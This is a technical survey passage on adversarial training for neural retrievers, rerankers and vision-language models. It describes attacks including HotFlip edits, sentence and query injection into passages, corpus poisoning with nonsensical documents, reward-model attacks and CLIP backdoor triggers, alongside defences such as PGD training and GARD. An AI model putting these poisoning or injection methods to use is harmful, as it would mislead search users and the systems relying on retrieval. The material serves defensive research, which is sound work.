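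Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.80, the hardest negative 0.78 and the other six 0.70. The relevant passage's share is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. PGD training perturbs the word-piece embeddings of the question and all eight passages to raise this loss. If the perturbation lowers the relevant passage's score to 0.79 and raises the hardest negative's to 0.79, the loss rises to 0.69. This sensitivity to small changes in the cosine may be why even very small radii affect a retriever.

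The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's score is that negative's share divided by τ, so it is largest for the hardest negatives. In the example, it is 11.9 for the hardest negative and 0.004 for each of the other six. If all the texts shared one radius, the search would barely change those six passages. Tamber and colleagues apply the procedure to every token in the batch, which suggests that each text, or even each word piece, has its own radius, but they don't specify this.

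Training on the perturbed texts teaches the model to keep ranking the relevant passage first when its embeddings shift slightly, and to keep ranking irrelevant passages low when theirs do. The second effect is more useful against an attacker who edits an irrelevant passage to raise its rank.

The loss has the same form for a reranker, but the search is less constrained. A retriever computes the question's vector once and compares it with all eight passages, so a single shift to the question has to work against all of them. A reranker reads the question again with every passage, so the search can shift the question one way for the relevant passage and another way for each negative.

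### FGSM training of retrievers

Lupart and Clinchant (2023) had already trained both dense and sparse retrievers with FGSM, the single-step method. Sparse retrievers represent a text by a weight for each word in the vocabulary, with most weights at zero. BERT produces the weights in their sparse retrievers, so these have embeddings to perturb, unlike DrQA's. They trained both types with and without distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the scores of another, usually larger model.

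FGSM training improved several of these retrievers on questions like those in their training data, on data from other domains and on questions with typos. Tamber and colleagues are only partly right that this was not work on defence. Lupart and Clinchant presented FGSM training as a remedy for brittle retrievers, and the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Y.-A. Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists their work among attempts to improve robustness. But the gains Lupart and Clinchant report are on typos and unfamiliar data, and neither involves an attacker who searches for the retriever's weaknesses.

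The survey also explains that "adversarial training" can be a confusing term in research on search, where it often means setting two networks against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, to improve ordinary results. Other work trains rerankers on altered text and focuses on synonyms. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Y.-A. Liu et al., 2024) uses a loss with one term for ranking well and another for keeping the output smooth. This loss is based on an analysis of ranking errors that a later section explains.

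### How Tamber and colleagues trained their models

Their retriever was E5-base, a model the size of BERT-base that had been pretrained with a contrastive loss but not fine-tuned on retrieval datasets. Their reranker was Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative language model. They replaced its output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single score. Both models were trained on four datasets: MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries and passages; Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google; HotpotQA; and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

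Tamber and colleagues call their method PGD, but it takes only one gradient step to find each perturbation. It starts from a random perturbation inside an L2 ball around the token embeddings, takes the step and projects the result back into the ball. Training then minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under the perturbation. The method is thus closer to Lupart and Clinchant's than the name suggests, and its results don't show what a search with several steps would achieve.

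They tried three radii for each model. For the retriever these were 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁶, or about 0.001, 0.004 and 0.016, and for the reranker they were half as large. The medium radius had the lowest ordinary loss on held-out training questions. The other two were meant to give a loss between that and the loss from training without perturbations. The retriever's largest radius narrowly missed this target, with a loss of 0.883 against 0.879 without perturbations.

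All these perturbations are small. If the radius applies to each word piece, a passage of 100 pieces can move by at most 0.004 × √100 = 0.04 at the retriever's medium radius. The smallest radius Zhu and colleagues used for a whole text was 0.15, which the retriever reaches only at its largest setting. A ball this small around one word's embedding is unlikely to contain another word's embedding.

### Five attacks on a ranking

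Tamber and colleagues tested their models with three attacks that edit an irrelevant passage and two that insert text. They illustrate the attacks with the query "is caffeine an narcotic" and a passage about trees, which their ordinary retriever should rank very low.

- Rudimentary manipulations insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words. After 407 of these edits to its second half, the passage about trees ranked first. It was mostly gibberish by then.
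- HotFlip replaces tokens with the help of the model's gradient. Forty replacements were enough for the passage about trees, and the result was a string of unrelated words.
- Swaps guided by masked language modelling use another model to suggest words that fit the context. After 113 swaps, the passage was still roughly readable, with trees that somehow got mixed up with coffee and sodium.
- In sentence injection, an advertisement for a health product raised the score of a passage that answered the question.
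- In query injection, an advertisement for a spy novel ranked first once it contained the question.

Of these attacks, HotFlip is the most similar to PGD. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding e, replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ should raise the score by about (e′ − e)·g. HotFlip uses this estimate to pick promising replacements. PGD uses the same gradient but stays within a tiny distance of e instead of switching to another token. HotFlip also needs access to the model's weights, while the other attacks need at most its scores.

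The three editing attacks keep the 16 most successful versions of a passage, try 16 new edits on each and repeat this for up to 512 steps. The passage has to outrank all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages against the retriever, but only the ordinary retriever's top 100 against the reranker. The 97 test questions, which have human relevance judgements, come from two years of the TREC Deep Learning track, a public evaluation of search systems, with 43 from one year and 54 from the other. Each question is paired with three irrelevant passages, so every success rate is based on 291 attempts.

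A search this large succeeds almost every time, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate. The average number of edits counts a failed attack as 512. A later section shows how much the success rate depends on search size.

### The retriever under attack

The table gives the results for the retriever. For the editing attacks, it shows the success rate and, in parentheses, the average number of edits. The last column is the mean nDCG@10 on twelve ordinary test sets, multiplied by 100.

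| Radius | Rudimentary | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 31.2% | 4.31% | 57.0 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 99.7% (64.9) | 100% (16.2) | 99.7% (35.9) | 30.8% | 4.42% | 57.4 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 98.6% (80.2) | 100% (17.4) | 100% (36.2) | 28.2% | 3.99% | 58.1 |
| 2⁻⁶ | 94.2% (124) | 100% (21.8) | 100% (41.2) | 27.0% | 3.76% | 57.3 |

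At the medium radius, rudimentary attacks needed 28% more edits than against the ordinary retriever. Part of this increase comes from three additional failed attacks, each counted as 512 edits. Without failed attacks, the average still rises from about 61 edits to 74, and to about 100 at the largest radius, so the retriever did become harder to fool.

PGD training helped much less against attacks that replace words. At the medium radius, HotFlip and the language-model swaps each needed about 7% more edits, and both still succeeded every time. At the largest radius, HotFlip needed only about six more replacements than it did without PGD training. An MS MARCO passage averages 56 words, so 80 rudimentary edits garble it badly, and a simple filter might catch it. The language-model swaps, which PGD training made only slightly harder, leave more natural text.

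Tamber and colleagues also measured how consistently robustness rose with the radius, using a rank correlation across individual questions. For PGD on the retriever, the correlation was 0.75 for rudimentary attacks, 0.62 for HotFlip and 0.47 for language-model swaps. The correlation measures how consistently the number of edits rises, but not by how much. The fairly high 0.62 for HotFlip corresponds to an increase from 16 replacements to 22.

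Sentence injection became somewhat less effective as the radius grew, even though an added sentence lies outside the ball at any radius. The share of inserted sentences that raised the score of an unrelated passage fell from 31.2% to 27.0%, with a correlation of −0.58. Query injection showed practically no trend, with a correlation of −0.06.

### Ordinary questions

The retriever's mean score rose at all three radii and was highest at the medium one. The table breaks down the retriever's scores at the smallest and largest radii and the reranker's scores at its own largest radius.

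| Test set | Retriever, ordinary | Retriever, 2⁻¹⁰ | Retriever, 2⁻⁶ | Reranker, ordinary | Reranker, 2⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 31.3 | 31.7 | 35.8 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| DBpedia (people, places and things) | 42.1 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
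| FEVER | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 40.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| HotpotQA | 69.7 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 37.6 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| Natural Questions | 51.6 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 74.4 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| TREC-COVID | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Touché (arguments) | 31.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 38.3 |
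| Mean | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 62.8 |

At the smallest radius, all twelve scores rose, mostly by less than a point. A gain this small on a single test set could be due to chance, and Tamber and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Still, the consistent improvement across all twelve scores is hard to dismiss.

At the largest radius, the mean was 57.3, but scores on individual test sets changed much more than the mean did. Eight rose, by as much as 4.5 points on Climate-FEVER, and four fell, including a drop of 9.1 points on Natural Questions. The mean of the other eleven test sets rose from 57.4 to 58.6.

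The drop is odd because Natural Questions was one of the four training sets, and the retriever improved on two of the others, HotpotQA and FEVER. The reranker's score on Natural Questions rose. A misprint in one cell cannot explain the drop, since the published mean is correct only with the lower figure. Tamber and colleagues do not discuss the drop, which could still come from a fault in the evaluation or a bad training run. Repeating the run would help to settle this.

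For question answering, this drop matters more than its weight in the mean. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA are the test sets closest to question answering, and the retriever's average on them fell from 54.0 to 50.9 at the largest radius. That radius gave the most protection of the three and a higher mean score than ordinary training, but it was a poor choice for answering questions.

### The reranker

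The ordinary reranker was already harder to attack than the ordinary retriever. HotFlip needed an average of 61.8 replacements for the reranker and 16.2 for the retriever. The comparison is rough because the reranker had far fewer competing passages to rank.

| Radius | Rudimentary | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
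| No perturbation | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| 2⁻¹¹ | 93.5% (134) | 98.3% (62.2) | 93.1% (92.1) | 19.3% | 2.98% | 61.6 |
| 2⁻⁹ | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76.2) | 94.9% (90.9) | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| 2⁻⁷ | 86.3% (213) | 97.6% (76.7) | 93.5% (102) | 20.5% | 4.86% | 62.8 |

PGD training again helped most against rudimentary edits. The average number of edits needed rose by 38% at the medium radius and by 75% at the largest. HotFlip needed 23% more replacements at the medium radius, a larger relative gain than for the retriever, but quadrupling the radius from there added almost nothing. The success rate of language-model swaps hardly changed.

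Query injection was more effective after adversarial training. At the largest radius, 4.86% of irrelevant passages ranked first once they contained the question, compared with 3.08% under ordinary training. The reranker trained at this radius was the most vulnerable to query injection, but it also had the best mean score on ordinary questions.

One possible explanation is that perturbed training makes the reranker rely more on evidence that survives a small shift in the embeddings. A word-for-word copy of the question is strong evidence of this kind, and it rarely appears in irrelevant passages in ordinary training data, so the contrastive loss would not train the reranker to discount it. Tamber and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the retriever showed no such increase at its own largest radius.

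At the largest radius, the reranker's ordinary accuracy rose on ten of the twelve test sets and fell by no more than 0.4 points on the other two. Over these three radii, the reranker mostly gained in both effectiveness and robustness, apart from query injection, whereas the survey by Y.-A. Liu and colleagues describes adversarial training in search as a trade-off between the two.

### Combining PGD with altered text

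Tamber and colleagues also trained on edited passages. Their loss for these passages follows from a simple rule: an edit that adds no relevant content should not raise a passage's score. If p′ is the edited version of passage p, they add the penalty

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(q,p')-s(q,p)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the edited passage scores no higher than the original, and it grows with the square of any increase. For the retriever, an increase of 0.01 in the cosine is large, but its square is only 0.0001, so the weight w has to be very large. For rudimentary edits at the medium setting, w was 2¹⁶, which gives a penalty of 6.6 for a 0.01 increase.

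Copying the question into a passage needs a different rule, because this may reasonably raise the passage's score. For this case, they put the question only into negative passages and penalised the retriever or reranker when one of these scored higher than the relevant passage.

The combined method uses PGD, rudimentary edits, HotFlip replacements and both forms of injection. Each passage receives only one kind of edit at a time, to save computation. The table compares the combined method with its parts, all at medium strength. Higher is better for the three editing attacks, where the figures are average numbers of edits, and lower is better for the injections.

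| Model and training | Rudimentary | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.31% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 3.99% | 58.1 |
| Retriever, rudimentary edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.48% | 57.4 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.74% | 56.8 |
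| Retriever, injection | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.70% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.28% | 57.7 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, PGD | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Reranker, rudimentary edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, injection | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
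| Reranker, combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training on injected text cut the success rate of sentence injection against the reranker from 21.1% to 0.2%, while PGD cut it only to 20.1%. But injection training gave no protection against the editing attacks, which needed slightly fewer edits to succeed against the injection-trained reranker than against the ordinary one. Each defence mainly protected against the kind of attack it was trained on, as AddSent training did for readers.

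Training on rudimentary edits was the exception, protecting the retriever against HotFlip better than training on HotFlip replacements did. It also protected both models better than PGD did against all three editing attacks. Rudimentary edits are easy to produce, since a program only has to shuffle characters and words. On this evidence, rudimentary edits and injections are a better starting point than PGD for protecting against edited passages.

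PGD's own contribution was probably to ordinary accuracy. The retriever's mean score was 58.1 with PGD alone, the highest of any single method, compared with 57.7 for the combined method and 57.4 for training on rudimentary edits alone. For the reranker, the combined method scored slightly higher than PGD alone. Tamber and colleagues did not train the combination without PGD, so they did not directly measure what PGD added to it.

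They also tried paraphrases written by a language model, training each scorer to give the paraphrase and the original similar scores. This raised the reranker's mean nDCG@10 to 62.3, about as much as PGD did, but it didn't make the editing attacks harder, and they left it out of the combination. A model can become better at ordinary search without becoming more robust, so PGD's gains in nDCG@10 don't by themselves show that it defends against attacks.

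Combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for the retriever and about 40 hours on four for the reranker. None of these methods slows down the finished model, but retraining a retriever changes the vectors it produces, so the operator must recompute the vectors for every passage in the collection.

### Generating poisoned documents as negatives

An embedding perturbation can also be used to write an actual document. Lupart later co-wrote *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025), which aims to create a nonsensical document that a retriever places next to a real one. The attacker does not know which questions users will ask.

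The attack uses two additional networks. A reconstruction model learns to recover a text from the vectors that the retriever computes for its tokens, and it gets about 99% of tokens right. A small perturbation model then learns, separately for each target document, to change those vectors. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}},\, 5)$$

L_MSE measures how far the vectors have moved, and L_CE measures how poorly the reconstructed text matches the original tokens. Minimising this loss keeps the vectors close to the original while changing as many words as possible. The cap of 5 limits how much changing words can lower the loss, because the optimisation was unstable without it. One document takes about two minutes, around a quarter of the time of the fastest HotFlip attack in the comparison.

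PGD training assumes that the text keeps its meaning, but Li and Lupart look for a text that has lost its meaning while its vectors have barely changed. In Jia and Liang's terms, their attack exploits overstability. Making a retriever more stable around each passage does not directly correct that fault, because the retriever has to learn to separate two texts that it currently treats as alike.

In a preliminary experiment, they tried to train SimLM, a dense retriever, to rank relevant documents above nonsensical ones. They took 7,000 pairs of questions and relevant documents from MS MARCO, generated one nonsensical counterpart for each document and used it as a negative in fine-tuning. As is common, they also used the relevant documents of other questions in the same batch as negatives, which Tamber and colleagues did not do.

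The attack's success rate fell by 7.9% in relative terms, averaged over six test sets, and mean nDCG@10 rose by 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack had succeeded on 98.4% of the rankings for the 2019 TREC questions, and a relative reduction of 7.9% would only lower that to about 91%. The attack counts as successful if the nonsensical document ranks above at least one relevant document. This is much easier than ranking first, so these rates cannot be compared with those of Tamber and colleagues.

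The effect was probably so small because the 7,000 pairs are only about 1% of the MS MARCO training pairs, and because the program generated all the documents in advance against the original SimLM. As training changed the retriever, those documents may have stopped being its hardest cases. PGD avoids this by generating new examples throughout training. Doing the same with these documents would take much more computation, since even the first 7,000 must have taken more than 200 hours at two minutes each. Li and Lupart report the effect only on their own attack, so it is unknown whether the retriever became more resistant to HotFlip or to a copied question.

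### Retrievers built on large language models

These experiments used small models, and as of October 2026 no study appears to have applied PGD training to a retriever built on a large language model. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen3 reranker, which was built from a generative language model but has only 0.6 billion parameters.

Such retrievers may need the training less. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that they resist corpus poisoning better than older retrievers and that larger models were generally more robust. The arrangement of a model's vectors, including how evenly they spread out in all directions (angular uniformity), also helped predict how stable the model was when a question was reworded. The retrievers' remaining weakness is synonyms. PGD might help with these if a synonym's vector lies close enough to the original word's, but the radii that Tamber and colleagues used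 are probably much too small to reach it.

Larger models that score text are not always harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues attacked versions of a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers during training, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Simple edits succeeded in 86%, 57% and 84% of attempts respectively, so the middle model was the most robust to these edits. Inserting a sentence raised the score of a good answer in 0.5% of cases for the smallest model and 2.0% for the largest.

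## Training models that search and answer with images as well as text

Image-text retrieval means finding the picture that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a picture. In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture. Both tasks take pixels as input, so PGD training can use its original form.

Most of these systems begin with an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of pictures and captions to give each picture a vector close to its caption's. A retrieval system compares these vectors directly. A question answering system passes the encoder's output through a small projection layer, which converts it into the form of word embeddings. A language model then takes these embeddings and the question as input. Adversarial training can perturb the pixels, the encoder's output vectors,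 or the text embeddings.

### Where to add the perturbation

VILLA (Gan et al., 2020) extended embedding perturbations from text to images. It perturbed image-region vectors and word embeddings, one kind at a time, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Like FreeLB, it was designed to raise ordinary test scores, and it did so on visual question answering and image-text retrieval. Because VILLA never changed any pixels, these gains are not evidence that the model could withstand altered images.

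Each place suits a different threat:

| Perturbed in training | Closest real change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A picture altered slightly all over | Pasted patches, reworded questions |
| Image vectors | None that an attacker can make directly | No link between the radius and a visible change |
| Text embeddings | A small shift in wording | Altered pictures, added sentences |
| Several at once | Changes to both picture and text | One radius may not suit every input |

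In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked models that judge sentiment or humour from video, speech and text. They perturbed the vectors of one kind of input at a time, with a radius set to the same fraction λ of those vectors' size. The damage differed between kinds of input, and on the sentiment data, attacks on video did the most.

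A linear approximation shows what determines the damage. If input m has vectors x_m and receives a share w_m of the radius, one gradient step raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\,\|x_m\|\,\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$$

An attacker therefore gains most by spending the whole radius on the input with the largest product of size and gradient.

Zhang's group improved robustness by perturbing every input during training and adding a penalty on the length of each input's gradient. Under a strong PGD attack, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.8% to 68.5% with the simplest of the four one-step training methods they tried, and by about four or five points with the others. Shifting the perturbation radius towards the weakest input during training lowered accuracy under the same attack with all four methods, in one case from 63.8% to 17.5%. Perturbing only the video also did worse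 than perturbing everything with three of the four methods.

These tests did not involve question answering or retrieval. The attacks also followed the gradient, so a penalty that shrinks gradients may hinder them without making the model's answers much more stable. The finding that the damage was unequal is more reliable. Anyone who perturbs images and text together should measure the effect on each before choosing the perturbation radii.

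### Training the image encoder

PGD training of an image-text retriever uses the same kind of contrastive loss as a text retriever, with the other captions in the batch as negatives. For a batch of B pictures x with captions t, and with cosine similarity s and temperature τ as before, the picture-to-caption half of the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln\frac{e^{s(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

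The caption-to-picture half of the loss swaps the roles of pictures and captions, and training averages the two halves. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels to make each picture resemble the wrong captions, and the model update then moves the picture's vector back towards its own caption.

TeCoA (2022), designed for image classification, trains CLIP's image encoder in this general way, using text to define the right answer. FARE (2024) needs no captions. It looks for the perturbation that moves a picture's vector furthest, then trains the encoder to return the vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered picture. Because this keeps the vectors in place, an operator can swap the new encoder into a finished system without retraining the rest. However, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that an encoder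 tied to CLIP's original vectors can become only moderately robust. Their question-answering results, described below, support this.

#### Altered pictures outside the radius

An experiment on backdoors shows which altered pictures pixel-level training covers. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it assigns the vector of a chosen concept to any picture containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. If the concept is "mushroom", a search for mushrooms may return any picture with the trigger.

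Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tried to remove such backdoors from CLIP without knowing the trigger. The methods they tested included PGD training with the contrastive loss, on both altered and clean pictures. The table gives the attack success rate on ImageNet classification for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Backdoor | Form of the trigger | Before training | After PGD training | After GARD |
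|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Pattern mixed into the whole picture | 99.20% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| SIG | Wave across the whole picture | 98.22% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| BadNets | Yellow square in one corner | 99.47% | 54.03% | 0.11% |
| BadCLIP | Optimised square in one corner | 99.38% | 76.58% | 0.03% |

PGD training removed the triggers that covered the whole picture but left the small squares largely effective. This is consistent with how PGD searches, since it considers only changes that keep every pixel within an L∞ radius. A yellow square changes a few pixels by far more than that, as does a false label pasted onto a chart.

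GARD, the method Wang's group proposed, adds a second search for this purpose. It uses six gradient steps to find a small change to the whole picture and another six to design a 32-by-32-pixel patch. Both searches maximise the distance between the altered picture's vector and the original's, and training then pulls the altered vectors back. The two searches protect against different backdoors. Without the patch search, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.84% of the time against another CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32. With only the patch search, BadVision, whose trigger is spread over the whole picture, succeeded 36.63% of the time.

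The method depends on a clean training set. Adding one poisoned picture to the 20,000 used for the repair raised BadCLIP's success rate from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%.

#### The effect on retrieval

Wang and colleagues report that PGD training markedly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet with every backdoor, and that GARD, which searches for perturbations in a similar way, reduced it less. They also ran GARD on image-text retrieval, but did not run PGD training on that task. These results are for ViT-B/32.

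| Backdoor | Clean retrieval accuracy, before | After GARD | Attack success, before | After GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.96% | 78.90% | 53.38% | 0.66% |
| Blended | 80.84% | 77.94% | 96.34% | 0.01% |
| SIG | 81.12% | 73.45% | 78.46% | 2.56% |
| BadEncoder | 82.84% | 79.30% | 100.00% | 0.62% |
| BadCLIP | 81.02% | 78.92% | 100.00% | 1.88% |
| BadVision | 81.20% | 76.42% | 99.94% | 0.02% |

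Clean accuracy fell in all six cases, by 3.8 points on average and by 7.7 for SIG. By contrast, Tamber and colleagues' text retriever gained accuracy from perturbed training at every radius they tried. The two results are hard to compare because GARD used 20,000 pairs to repair a damaged model, while Tamber's group trained a retriever for its task. The perturbations were also very different, since Tamber's group barely moved each word's embedding and GARD's patch replaced part of the picture.

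### Training the model that answers

Malik and colleagues studied what happens after the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, which joins the encoder to Vicuna, a language model with seven billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages. The first uses pictures and captions to train the projection layer, which translates the encoder's vectors for Vicuna. The second, instruction tuning, trains the projection layer and Vicuna together on questions and requests about pictures.

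They added PGD training to the second stage. PGD increases the same loss as it does for text models that generate their answers, but it perturbs the image's pixels within an L∞ radius. The gradient passes back through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the image. They used three PGD steps and a radius of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and kept the encoder's weights fixed.

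The tests used a radius of 8, usually written 8/255, and an attacker with access to all the weights. The main attack first runs 100 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against several reference answers for each picture. It then attacks the surviving pictures again with more precise arithmetic. The table averages results on two captioning sets and four question answering sets, with 500 pictures from each. The captioning score is CIDEr, which compares a caption with several that people wrote and can exceed 100. The question answering score is percentage accuracy.

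| Image encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Original CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP, a method similar to FARE | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

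AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder the same size as the CLIP model in the table. Its developers trained it adversarially from the start on a very large collection of web images and captions, without requiring its vectors to stay close to CLIP's. LLaVA had to learn to use the new vectors, which it did through its ordinary two-stage training.

Most of the robustness came from this change of encoder. Compared with FARE, it added 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of question answering accuracy under attack, and also improved the clean scores. Adversarial instruction tuning then added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 points of accuracy.

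The final stage lowered clean accuracy on questions from 51.9% to 49.4% and the clean captioning score from 96.1 to 92.1. The loss in accuracy may be acceptable for a question-answering system that is likely to be attacked. The trade-off looks poor for captioning, where the model lost four points on clean images and gained about two on attacked ones. A larger encoder from the same family, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored 44.2 on attacked captions and 100.0 on clean ones without any adversarial training of the language model.

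Some ordinary scores fell, but adversarial instruction tuning raised mean F1 from 83.4 to 84.8 on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. The original CLIP scored 86.4 and FARE scored 77.1.

#### What each part contributes

In the second row of the large table, adversarial instruction tuning on top of the original CLIP nearly halved the captioning score and gave no protection. After an attack, the projected vectors for a picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those for the unaltered picture, compared with about 0.95 in the fully trained robust model. At 0.53, the vectors may no longer contain enough information about the picture to answer from. Training the language model to give the right answer anyway would then teach it to rely less on the picture, which could explain why the clean scores also dropped sharply.

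With a robust encoder, the vectors still move a little when a picture is altered, and ordinary instruction tuning trains the language model only on vectors from unaltered pictures. Adversarial instruction tuning trains it on the shifted vectors. It searches for perturbations that disrupt a particular answer, whereas the encoder's training searched for ones that disrupt the match between picture and caption.

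Question-answering accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% without adversarial instruction tuning to 27.3% with one-step training and 30.2% with three steps, but was 29.8% with five. Updating the encoder during instruction tuning lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and Malik's group concluded that the encoder's earlier robustness has to be preserved. Adding perturbations to LLaVA's first training stage as well made little difference.

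They also tested attacks meant to make the model produce a particular caption, running them for 10,000 steps on 25 pictures with three target captions for each. The attacks almost always succeeded against the original CLIP and mostly succeeded against FARE at a radius of 8, while both AdvXLCLIP-L models largely resisted them.

Malik and colleagues tested a defence that requires no retraining. They added random noise to each picture before the original CLIP-based model processed it, which raised its scores under attack to levels comparable with those of the robust models. The defence held when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but they say this result does not extend to an attacker who can adapt fully to the defence.

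#### Choosing an encoder before training

Training a LLaVA model for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik's group devised a quick check. They fit a single linear map from the candidate's vectors to CLIP's, then used CLIP's text encoder to classify attacked pictures through the map. Encoders trained adversarially on pictures and captions did much better on this check than those trained adversarially on ImageNet labels alone, and they also did better inside LLaVA. One ImageNet-only encoder, a ViT-B/16, scored 54.3 on clean captions and 7.3 under attack.

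They conclude that training on captions matters more than scale. The comparison does not fully separate the two, because the ImageNet-only encoders were also smaller and saw far less data. Better evidence comes from AdvXL-H, a version of AdvXLCLIP-H with further adversarial training on ImageNet. This classification training made the encoder less useful to the language model, lowering the clean captioning score from 100.0 to 82.9 and the score under attack from 44.2 to 32.9.

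### Questions about text in pictures

Adversarial training removed some of the model's abilities, including reading text in images. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, such as the words on a sign. OKVQA questions need outside knowledge, usually about the objects shown. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy with each encoder and ordinary instruction tuning.

| Image encoder | OKVQA, clean | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
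|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.3% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 52.4% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 53.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 45.0% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 51.2% | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 53.8% | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 54.9% | 42.3% | 17.8% |

FARE lost 7% of CLIP's accuracy on OKVQA and 28% on TextVQA. Further training on ImageNet lowered AdvXL-H's accuracy on TextVQA from 42.3% to 21.0%, but lowered its accuracy on OKVQA by less than four points. FARE and Sim-CLIP were also adversarially trained on ImageNet. Its pictures mostly show objects, so training on them does little to preserve the shapes of letters. Letters are also fine detail, and an encoder that learns to ignore small changes to pixels may lose some of them.

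An average over several question sets would hide much of this damage, so anyone who applies PGD training to a system that reads charts, scanned pages or screenshots should measure its reading separately and prefer an encoder trained on captions. Even the best encoder in the table answered fewer than one in five of these questions correctly under attack.

### Perturbing the instruction

Researchers also vary the text that comes with an image. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and returns a reward. The standard method, GRPO, raised accuracy on most test sets but made the models sensitive to the prompt's instructions for presenting answers. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 41.4% when the instruction changed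 to an equivalent one.

Their method, PIRL, perturbs the embeddings of the instruction and leaves the picture and the question alone. The usual search does not work here, because the reward comes from a checking program and has no gradient. PIRL estimates one by sampling. The model writes G answers under the current perturbation, the program gives each a reward R_i, and the estimate is

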